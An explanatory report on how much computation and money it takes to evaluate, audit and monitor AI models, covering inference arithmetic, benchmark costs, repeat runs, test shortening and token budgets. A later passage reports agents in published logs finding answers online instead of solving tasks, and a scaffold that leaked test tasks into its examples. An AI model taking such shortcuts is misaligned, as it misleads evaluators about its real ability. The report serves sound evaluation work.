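# How much computation it takes to test and audit AI model outputs

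## What has to be computed when a model is tested or its outputs are checked

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test these models before release and check their outputs afterwards. Most of the computing goes into running the model being tested and, often, a second model that grades its outputs. People also have to design the tests, read samples of the results and decide what they mean. The amount of computing varies widely. A short set of questions may take half an hour on one chip, while a company that screens every reply from a popular service needs chips for as long as the service runs.

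### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually before or around release. It requires a model, a set of test items (questions or tasks) and a protocol that fixes the prompt wording, settings and scoring method. It produces a score with a margin of error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats cost as part of the design in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends small trial runs on part of the data first, to catch bugs before they use up the budget.

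An audit checks a model, its outputs or its developer's safety claims against a stated standard, and ends in a report. Auditors work mostly from text that already exists. Under the same guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded it. They should also record the model version, provider, code version and settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without them. With these records, an auditor can read the logs or run a scanning model over them without running the original model again.

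When an auditor doubts that the stated model produced the stated text, a record is not enough. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) examines audits that re-run a sample of the computation and compare the results, so the computation in that sample is done twice. The re-runs matched the originals to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, the same software and the same number of requests processed together, except in a few low-level routines whose order of addition varies.

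Monitoring is the automatic checking of outputs while a model is in use. It takes in live traffic and produces flags, blocked replies and running counts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. The paper also explains that monitoring is still needed after pre-release testing because those tests mostly happen in controlled settings and a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. For computing needs, the big difference from evaluation and auditing is that users determine the volume if every output has to be checked, whereas an evaluator chooses the number of test items and an auditor chooses the sample size.

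### Tokens, agent runs and judge models

Models handle text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes its two stages in detail. In the first, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results in a cache. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, which makes this stage much harder to speed up than the first.

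An agent run is one attempt at a task by a model that acts in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Each tool result is added to the record, and the whole record becomes the model's input for the next step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final record holds 100,000 tokens, but the inputs to the 50 steps total 2.55 million because each includes everything up to that point. The cache avoids most of the repeated arithmetic, but it takes up memory, and the chips have to fetch it for every token the model generates.

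A judge model grades or classifies another model's outputs, and the computation it needs depends heavily on the form of the verdict. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses similar scoring models that developers use in training. A scorer that returns a single number needs one pass over the finished text, which takes considerably less computation than generating text. A scorer that assesses every intermediate step may need many passes. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the grade has to generate text token by token. The International Network's guidance also calls for checking a judge by comparing its grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

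### Two operations per parameter per token

A model consists of parameters, numbers that training has fixed. To process one token, the chip multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two arithmetic operations, so

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

The rule counts only active parameters because many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Epoch AI uses as its example, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token. The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. Attention adds operations in proportion to the length of the text so far. The addition is small for short texts but significant for long agent records, where the rule gives an underestimate.

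For example, an evaluator might run 1,000 prompts that take 1,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters. That is a million tokens at 2×10¹¹ operations each, or 2×10¹⁷ operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes. The same arithmetic applies to an audit that re-runs the model. If the auditor re-computes 3,200 sampled sequences of 6,000 tokens each on a model of the same size, that takes about 3.8×10¹⁸ operations, and the same chip would need almost 11 hours.

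The weak point in such sums is the word "sustains". Manufacturers advertise peak speeds, and a chip that is writing text usually gets nowhere near them, because it spends its time fetching parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the simplest version, for a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts. The time per token is the larger of two quantities:

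- the time to read the parameters: bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth
- the time to do the arithmetic: 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed

The batch size is the number of requests that the chip handles together. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations and read 4×10¹² bytes a second, and the model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, all of them active. For each token, reading the parameters takes 25 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.2 milliseconds. With a single request, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the chip produces 40 tokens a second. With 125 requests, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each request still gets 40 tokens a second, but the chip now produces 5,000 in total. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) explains that the chip loads the parameters once and reuses them for every request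 in the batch.

On this basis, the 1,000 prompts take about seven hours to run one at a time, or 200 seconds in full batches, assuming the model writes nearly all of the tokens. The 33 minutes above corresponds to running this chip at a tenth of its peak.

In measurements, chips fall short of their peak speeds by an amount that depends on the set-up. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 real runs and estimated that chips reach 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data. For single requests to small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much slower L4 reached about 81%. Testers who send one prompt at a time to a fast chip therefore leave most of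 its bandwidth unused.

Long texts slow generation further. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each request in a batch has its own cache, which the chip must re-read at every step, so larger batches do not reduce this work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but about 500 million, one fortieth as many, if each came with 128,000. Agent runs have long records, so they fall at the slow end of this range.

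### From operations to money

Most outside evaluators never see the chips. They pay a provider per token, and the bill for a test follows from

cost = tests × repeats × (tokens per run × price per token + grading cost).

"Tests" is the number of items. Repeats are needed because a model's answers can vary, so one answer per item is weak evidence of how it performs. The International Network's guidance therefore recommends several trials per item. It notes that outputs can differ even with the randomness setting at zero, for example because the provider groups requests into different batches. Repeats multiply everything inside the bracket. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running a $40,000 set of agent tests eight times instead of once would raise the cost to about $320,000.

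Providers charge less per token for input than for output, but prices differ far more between models. The same article quotes $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, and $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older models by now. An evaluator who rents chips can work out a price from the operations. At $2 an hour, the rate that Erdil assumes for an H100, the million tokens in the illustration cost $1.11 if the job takes 33 minutes and about $14 if it takes seven hours. The difference comes only from batching, since the model and the number of operations are the same.

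Grading should be a separate term in the estimate because its cost can be calculated quite differently. Matching a multiple-choice answer against a key takes almost no computation, while a judge model uses tokens and a human grader is paid wages. Suppose the evaluator runs the 1,000 prompts five times each, at $10 per million tokens, with a judge model that costs 0.2 cents per answer. Each answer then costs 1.2 cents, including grading, and the whole test costs $60. If an expert paid $60 an hour also checks the judge on 5% of the answers, at five minutes each, the 250 checks take about 21 hours and add $1,250. Human grading can easily cost more than computation in a cheap test, though the opposite may be true for long agent runs.

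The equation also covers auditing and monitoring. An audit of stored outputs requires only grading, so the generation term drops out unless the auditor re-runs the model. For monitoring, "tests" becomes the number of outputs served, and repeats are normally one. The service already generates these outputs, so monitoring adds only the computation for grading. Even a very small amount per output matters, because it is multiplied by the entire traffic.

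### Work that many machines can share

Adding machines can shorten a job without changing the total work, which is the machine time of all its steps added together. Suppose a launderette has ten loads of washing, and each needs 40 minutes in a washer and then 50 minutes in a dryer. The total work is 900 minutes. With one washer and one dryer, the first load is ready after 90 minutes and another follows every 50, so the wall-clock time, from start to finish, is nine hours. With ten of each machine, the wall-clock time is 90 minutes. The throughput, the number of loads finished per unit of time, is six times higher, but the total work is the same. An eleventh washer would not save any more time, because each load must still be washed before it is dried. Those two steps, which take 90 minutes, form the critical path, the longest series of steps in which each must wait for the one before.

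A badly stained shirt has to be washed, dried and inspected before anyone can choose the next treatment. Six rounds take nine hours but need only one of the 20 machines, so the other 19 could be switched off.

Computer scientists define both quantities formally. Besta and colleagues use "work" for the total number of operations and "depth" for the longest sequential chain, which sets a lower bound on the running time. Separate test prompts, like the ten loads, don't depend on each other, so an evaluator can send them all at once if there are enough chips and the provider permits it. Grading need not add much to the wait either, because finished answers can go to the judge while the model is still writing the longer ones. Within a single answer, each token depends on the one before it, and parallel work elsewhere doesn't remove that dependency.

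Engineers can shorten the chain somewhat. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model verifies them in one pass, which Epoch AI says roughly triples the speed of the writing stage at a given batch size. Splitting a model across several chips also speeds up each token, but the chips have to exchange results at every layer. Erdil shows that beyond a certain number of chips, adding more makes each token slower because of this communication, regardless of budget.

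A system produces far more tokens per second in total than any one user receives. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate around 400,000 tokens per second when running Kimi K2.6. An individual user of a commercial service receives about 30 to 60 per second.

At 40 tokens a second per request, the time needed to generate the illustration's million tokens depends on how many can be generated in parallel. Eight chips with full batches can generate 1,000 separate answers of 1,000 tokens in 25 seconds. One agent run that writes a million tokens in a single chain takes about seven hours, plus any time the tools need. The total work is 2×10¹⁷ operations in both cases by the two-operations rule, but seven more chips would not bring the agent run close to 25 seconds.

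## What one evaluation costs, and how far the cost can be cut

Evaluating one model once can cost from a few cents to more than $10,000. Most of that range comes from differences in the provider's price per token and in the work each test item requires. An item may be a question with a short answer, a task that takes an agent dozens of steps, or a research problem that requires the agent to train another model.

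### Fixed question sets

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) lists the fees or computing time needed to test each of 30 models on HELM, a broad collection of tests from Stanford University in which models answer short questions, summarise articles and classify texts. For models that companies sold access to over the internet, the fees ranged from $85 to $10,926. The $85 was for a code-writing model that received about 60,000 queries, a tenth of the usual number. The cheapest text model cost $168. The researchers ran the open models themselves, which took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours per model (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI models).

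Most of the difference in cost among the paid models comes from their prices per token. OpenAI's davinci and babbage each received 606,253 queries and processed about 422 million tokens. Davinci cost $8,440 at $20 per million tokens, while babbage cost $211 at 50 cents per million. For the open models, the two-operations rule gives a rough check. Meta's OPT, with 175 billion parameters, processed 610 million tokens, which requires about 2.1×10²⁰ operations. Over 3,400 GPU-hours, that is 17 trillion operations a second per chip, about a sixth of the speed assumed in the 33-minute example above.

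These bills already cover three runs of each test, with different worked examples in the prompt each time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the total cost as roughly $100,000.

A narrow test of small models now costs very little. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects models' decisions, made 16,564 calls to eight models in its main experiment. The calls used 9.4 million tokens and cost $5.35, half of it for Claude Haiku 4.5. The almost 2,000 calls to Mistral-7B cost three cents.

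Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have pushed the cost per question back up. On difficult mathematics, science and programming questions, the models in *Reasoning Shift* (2026) typically generated 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per question. Qwen3.5-27B cost $1.56 per million output tokens in that study, so an answer in that range would cost 0.8 to 4.7 cents. HELM's davinci queries averaged 1.4 cents each, although the price per token was almost 13 times higher. Running all the models in *Reasoning Shift* on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $180.

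Developers incur these costs many times over because they test a model repeatedly while they train it. The makers of Pythia, a family of 16 small models, released 154 saved versions of each, or 2,464 in all, so that others could study how abilities develop during training. Perlitz and colleagues observed that testing so many versions can cost more than the training did.

### Agent benchmarks

The most detailed public figures on the cost of evaluating agents come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. The average run therefore used about 115,000 tokens and cost about $1.84.

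Costs vary widely around the average. One pass through ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average across models, whereas one pass through Online Mind2Web, where agents complete 300 tasks on websites, cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) examined the cost records of 242 passes, which totaled about $46,000. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, where agents fix 50 real software faults, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32.

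The largest single bill was for GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. Running OpenAI's o3 model on 165 questions cost $2,828.54, and it answered 28.48% of them correctly, according to the leaderboard's page *o3 Medium (April 2025)*. That is about $17 per question, more than 900 times HELM's cost per query for its most expensive model.

Higher spending often improved accuracy very little. On the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page, Claude Opus 4 leads with 64.85% at a cost of $665.89, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet follows with 64.24% at $122.49. The gap is one question out of 165, and each system went through the set only once. Kapoor and colleagues also compared models at higher and lower reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave the same or lower accuracy. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the most expensive setting brings out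 a model's best performance.

### Tests that include training or experiments

In some benchmarks, an agent has to train models or repeat published research, so the evaluator pays for the experiments as well as the agent's tokens. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares four of these benchmarks, using rental prices of $2.50 an hour for an H100 and $1.50 for an A10, a smaller Nvidia chip.

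| Test | One full evaluation of one system | Chip time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 data-science competitions, 24 hours each | 1,800 A10-hours | $5,500 with model fees |
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering problems, up to 8 hours each on 1 to 6 chips | 56 to 336 H100-hours | $140 to $840 without model fees |
| PaperBench | 20 machine-learning papers to reproduce, 12 hours each | 240 A10-hours | $9,500 with model fees and grading |
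| The Well | 80 training runs of 12 hours each | 960 H100-hours | $2,400 |

In MLE-bench, chips and tokens cost almost the same. The chips in its example cost $2,700, and the 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens used by OpenAI's o1-preview cost about $2,800. Comparing six models with three attempts each would cost about $100,000.

The Well, which involves no agent, is a collection of physics simulations for testing neural networks that predict how fluids, stars or living tissue change over time. The evaluator trains the proposed network on each of 16 datasets at five learning rates (the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model), so one evaluation takes 80 training runs. Someone who only wanted to use the network on one dataset might need a single run.

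RE-Bench takes less computation by comparison because it has few problems and a firm time limit. But its human baseline required up to 568 hours of expert time. METR, the organisation that tests AI models and made the benchmark, collected 71 attempts by human experts under similar limits, each lasting up to eight hours.

### The software around the model

An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, records its steps and controls when the model is called again. Some scaffolds retry failed actions or let the model continue long after it has gone wrong, and every extra step uses tokens.

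Running o3 on GAIA cost $2,828.54 with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. With a scaffold written for research questions, the same model attempted the same questions for $136.39, about 21 times less, and scored higher, at 32.73%. But in HAL's other comparisons with the model held fixed, the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 cases, though usually less accurate.

In other comparisons, it is less clear what caused the difference in cost. Kapoor and colleagues describe two systems that cost $171 and $1,577 on Online Mind2Web and differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but the systems used different models as well as different scaffolds. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks in Exgentic, a $22,000 series of agent tests, and attributes it to the scaffold. But according to *General Agent Evaluation*, the study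 behind Exgentic, the tests combined five agents with three models on six benchmarks, so part of the difference may come from model prices.

The general point has better evidence. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, cites experiments in which changing a model's scaffold changed the cost substantially but the success rate only slightly. The cost of testing a model is therefore undefined until the evaluator chooses a scaffold.

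### The judge's share of the bill

PaperBench breaks the reproduction of its 20 papers into 8,316 criteria, an average of 416 per paper, and a judge model decides whether the agent has met each one. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 for the whole test, on top of $8,000 in fees for the agent. With the larger o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is about twice the agent's fees.

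Even for question sets, judging the answers can take more money or computing time than generating them. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of 35 medical benchmarks, uses a "jury" of several judge models for open-ended answers. Testing Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost at most $359.33 and the jury at most $771.73, assuming that every answer has the maximum length. The jury processed less than a sixth as many tokens, but each token cost about 14 times as much. In *GISTBench* (2026), which tests whether models can infer people's interests from their online activity, evaluating a small Llama model takes 162 H100-hours, 108 of them for the judge.

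Careful test design can remove most of this computation. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or bookings in a database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct. A short program can then compare the actual state with the correct one and search the agent's replies for required facts. The work instead went into preparing the test. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each of 115 shop tasks more than 40 times, for a total of over 4,600 agent runs before the test was ready. The automatic check can also miss violations of the shop's rules. For example, an agent that returns an item without first asking the customer to confirm still passes if the final database is correct.

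### Repeats

A pass rate from single runs does not show whether an agent can solve the same task again. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If an agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The evaluator then averages over all tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%. Its pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%, and its pass^8 is zero.

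OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the τ-bench shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed. The second figure would have been 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others. GPT-4o was evidently dependable on some tasks and erratic on many more, and an evaluator could not have told which were which from a single attempt at each.

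For a customer-service agent, all eight attempts matter. When the question is whether a model can do something dangerous, one success may be enough, and the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

The agent with six successes in eight has a pass@3 of 100%, because any three of its attempts include at least one success. Both measures come from the same runs, so an evaluator who has repeated the task can report both.

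HAL's set of agent tests costs $40,000 and would cost $320,000 with eight runs. Eight evaluations of a single agent on PaperBench would cost over $75,000. HAL's operators have paused adding new models and are concentrating on reliability.

### Which questions carry the information

Evaluators can save money by leaving out questions that reveal little. The usual mathematical basis is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

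p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The amount that the answer reveals about θ, known as the Fisher information, is

I(θ) = a² × p × (1 − p).

A question gives the most information about a model's ability at p = 50%, and the amount shrinks towards zero for questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. With a = 1, a question at 50% gives 0.25 units of information and a question at 95% gives 0.0475, so 19 questions at 50% give as much information as 100 at 95%.

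An analyst first estimates a and b for every question from the full results of earlier models. A new model then answers a small selection of the questions. The analyst finds the θ that best fits those answers and uses the first formula to predict the model's results on the rest. The tinyBenchmarks method applied item response theory to MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with 14,000 questions, and estimated scores from 100 questions with an error of about 2%, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

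Anchor Points uses one question to represent a whole group of questions that largely the same models get right. With between 1 and 30 questions, it ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt on GLUE, an older set of language tasks.

Flash-HELM, from Perlitz and colleagues, reduces computation by running fewer models on the full test rather than by choosing better questions. Every model first takes a very short version of the test, and only the leading candidates go on to longer ones. If an evaluator gives 30 models 1% of the questions each and then runs the full test on the best three, the total is 3.3 full tests instead of 30. This loses nothing important if the evaluator needs only a rough order for the other models. Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's ranking of models stayed nearly the same with 100 to 200 times less computation, so most of the original computation added precision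 that the ranking didn't need.

### Shorter tests for agents

Agent benchmarks leave much less room for cuts. They usually have a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, so a 200-fold reduction would often leave less than one task. The tasks also have less in common, which makes one a poor substitute for another. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between agents' results on one task and their results on another was only 0.03 to 0.30 on eight benchmarks.

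In Ndzomga's method, the evaluator looks up how often earlier agents solved each task, keeps the tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70%, and runs new agents only on those. The range is centered on 50% because the information formula peaks there. On seven benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making the tests 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times. Across the six benchmarks with cost data, the typical savings add up to about $447 per agent.

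To test whether a subset of tasks preserved the rankings, Ndzomga repeatedly set aside some agents, chose tasks using the other agents' results, and predicted how the missing agents would rank. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.93, even for agents with a scaffold absent from the earlier data. Random sets of the same size did well on average but sometimes did badly, with correlations as low as 0.54 on Online Mind2Web. Choosing only the hardest tasks was by far the worst option, because tasks that every agent fails can't be used to rank them.

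Predictions of the actual scores were much weaker. Ndzomga measured them with R², the share of the variation in agents' scores that the predictions explain. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the scaffold was new, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. A new scaffold can raise or lower all the agents' scores without changing their ranking.

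The filter also relies on past results, and Ndzomga recommends full results from at least five to ten agents, and closer to 15 for stable comparisons. The filter doesn't work for SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, because only four of its 65 tasks fall in the middle range. When much stronger models arrive, tasks that used to be medium become easy, so the evaluator has to run the full set again and make a new selection.

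Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, went back a step and asked what an extra dollar of testing should buy. Their formula for the reliability of a model ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s)),

where M is the variation between models that persists whatever the conditions. T is the variation that arises because some models happen to suit certain tasks, and S is the same for scaffolds. R is the remaining noise, t the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. If t grows without limit, the terms with T and R disappear, but S/s stays exactly as it was.

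That term was large. On HAL's benchmarks, an unlimited number of additional tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator who wants to compare models on web tasks should therefore spend the money on more scaffolds rather than more tasks. If the aim is instead to rank complete systems, each with its own scaffold, then the scaffold is part of what the test is meant to measure, and the reliability of the existing results is already between 0.935 and 0.994.

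Drawing tasks from more benchmarks also makes a ranking more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project that, for the same total number of tasks, a ranking across different kinds of work has a reliability of 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they come from nine. They put the cost of the full HAL set at over $47,000. A balanced selection would reach about the same reliability for $19,000, and 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 for $8,144. That last figure is a little over a sixth of the full cost, a bigger saving than Ndzomga's filter achieves. However, it is a projection from a statistical model of old results, and it applies to evaluators who want one overall ranking and can accept a less precise one.

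There is no general method for reducing the computation when training is part of the test. Stopping a training run early changes the result the evaluator wanted to measure, and every item is a different experiment. The available shortcuts all narrow what the evaluation measures. PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, that grades the agent's code without running the experiments. This halves the cost of running the agent to about $4,000 and cuts grading to $10 per paper, but it doesn't test whether the code produces the published results. NAS-Bench-101 provides a table of results for a large number of network designs trained in advance, which took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. Users can look up a design in seconds, but only if it is in the table.

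### Rare dangerous outputs

All these methods are for evaluators who want a ranking or an average. Safety evaluators often want to know whether a model ever produces a particular output, such as working instructions for a weapon. Suppose five prompts out of 10,000 make a model do this. They change its average score by 0.05 percentage points, so a subset without them gives practically the same ranking. A random sample of 100 of the 10,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of missing all five.

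Selecting prompts by information makes this worse. If every earlier model responded safely to a prompt, its pass rate p is 100%, so p × (1 − p) is zero. The formula discards the prompt because it doesn't help rank the earlier models, but a new model may be the first to fail on it. The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities, where the most important tasks are often those that no earlier agent could do. Ndzomga's filter removes these tasks by design, and he advises against using it when the evaluator needs to make claims about absolute ability. Shortened tests are good for choosing between models or tracking progress, but a search for rare failures needs a sample size calculated for that purpose.

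### Prices fall while tests grow

The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, compared the prices of models that reach a fixed benchmark score, such as GPT-4's score on doctoral-level science questions. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and Cottier considers it unclear whether such rapid falls will continue. Prices of existing models can also drop sharply. OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% by the time Kapoor and colleagues published their results.

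The cost of testing has not fallen as fast as the price per token because newer models can write many more tokens per query. *Reasoning Shift* gives 2026 prices for Google's Gemma 4 31B of $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. HELM's 422 million tokens for davinci would cost less than $170 at these prices, about a fiftieth of the original $8,440. But if Gemma 4 reasoned at length and wrote 5,000 tokens for each of the 606,253 queries, the bill would be about $1,270, and with 30,000 tokens it would be about $7,330. The upper figure, which is close to what davinci cost in 2022, is an extreme case because most of HELM's questions are too easy to need that much reasoning.

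The newest models are the most expensive to evaluate because they have the highest prices and their scores often keep rising as they receive more tokens. The evaluator therefore has to decide how large a token budget to pay for. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year.

A test that costs $100,000 today would cost about $11,000 in a year if prices fell ninefold, and $111 if they fell 900-fold. But Cottier argues that waiting defeats the purpose of the test, because the same price cut makes the capability cheaper for everyone, and many more people can use it by the time the test is run. This argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities. Waiting a few months to run a routine comparison of customer-service agents does society little harm.

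### Using old runs again

Some evaluations need no new runs. Kapoor and colleagues published all of HAL's logs. Two studies, one by Ndzomga and one by Hardy and colleagues, based most of their work on the results, so neither had to pay $40,000 to find out how many tasks were unnecessary.

Researchers can also use logs to answer questions that nobody had in mind at the time of the runs. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search 1,634 records from three benchmarks for shortcuts and mistakes. They found eight cases in which an agent had come across the answer online instead of working it out. A similar search showed that one scaffold for τ-bench included actual test tasks among its examples, so they withdrew its results. At Gemma 4's input price, a judge model could read all 2.5 billion tokens of the HAL logs once for $350, less than 1% of what the runs cost. A more capable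 judge would cost more, and people would still have to check a sample of its findings.

Most evaluators publish only a final score, so a company, a university and an auditor may each pay for nearly the same test. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to release one table with a row for every agent and task, showing the result, the scaffold, the model and the date. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has gone further with Every Eval Ever, a shared format for detailed results. It includes programs that convert the logs of common testing tools, and dozens of contributors have added data. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which promotes the project, claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the shortening methods combined. The article gives no calculation, but the claim is at least plausible for agent tests, since a second use halves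 the cost per user and the mid-difficulty filter saves only slightly more than half.

Old logs apply only to the model version and scaffold that produced them. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, so a log from March may not apply to the model customers use in June. Publishing unprotected logs is also risky because agents that search the web can then find more of the tasks and answers.

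## How large a token budget long tasks need

To decide when to stop an agent on a long task, many evaluators set a token budget, the largest number of tokens the agent may use on one attempt. A small budget saves money, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this effect in *More compute, more capability* (2026). The paper treats a model's capability as a curve over computation instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

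Until recently, a larger token budget rarely changed the result, because agents lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed.

### One long run gives the whole curve

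*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments in detail. The experiments covered seven benchmarks and 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 up to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took five of the benchmarks, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Data for the other two benchmarks came from earlier AISI tests. In one, ten models attempted 71 narrow cyber tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and find hidden text. In the other, five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network.

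The maximum budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read or wrote, including the parts of the record it reread at every step. By this count, the 50-step agent run described earlier, with 2.55 million input tokens, would exceed a budget of 2.5 million. To let agents run much longer, the software replaced older parts of the record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent reaches that point after about 65 steps and 4.3 million tokens, and a budget of 50 million lasts roughly 750 steps.

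The evaluators did not have to repeat the test at every budget. They let each run continue up to the maximum and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first reached its best score. The score at any smaller budget t is then

score(t) = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of s over all runs with κ ≤ t,

where N is the number of runs, s is a run's final score (1 or 0 on most of the benchmarks) and κ is the number of tokens it had used when it got there. A run that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at 10 million and as a success at 50 million. An agent that knew it had only 10 million tokens might have worked differently, so the lower part of the curve is an approximation.

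Agents could also submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. In half of the runs on the five main tests, the software reported whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic for programming and hacking, where an agent can check whether its code works, but much less so for a medical question. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

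### What the larger budgets revealed

For the five main tests, McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that other evaluators usually allow with their own.

| Test | Usual budget (upper end) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
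| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget. This may be because the agents had no tools and little to check their answers against, but McFadyen and colleagues can't rule out that the judge model or the scaffold limited the scores instead.

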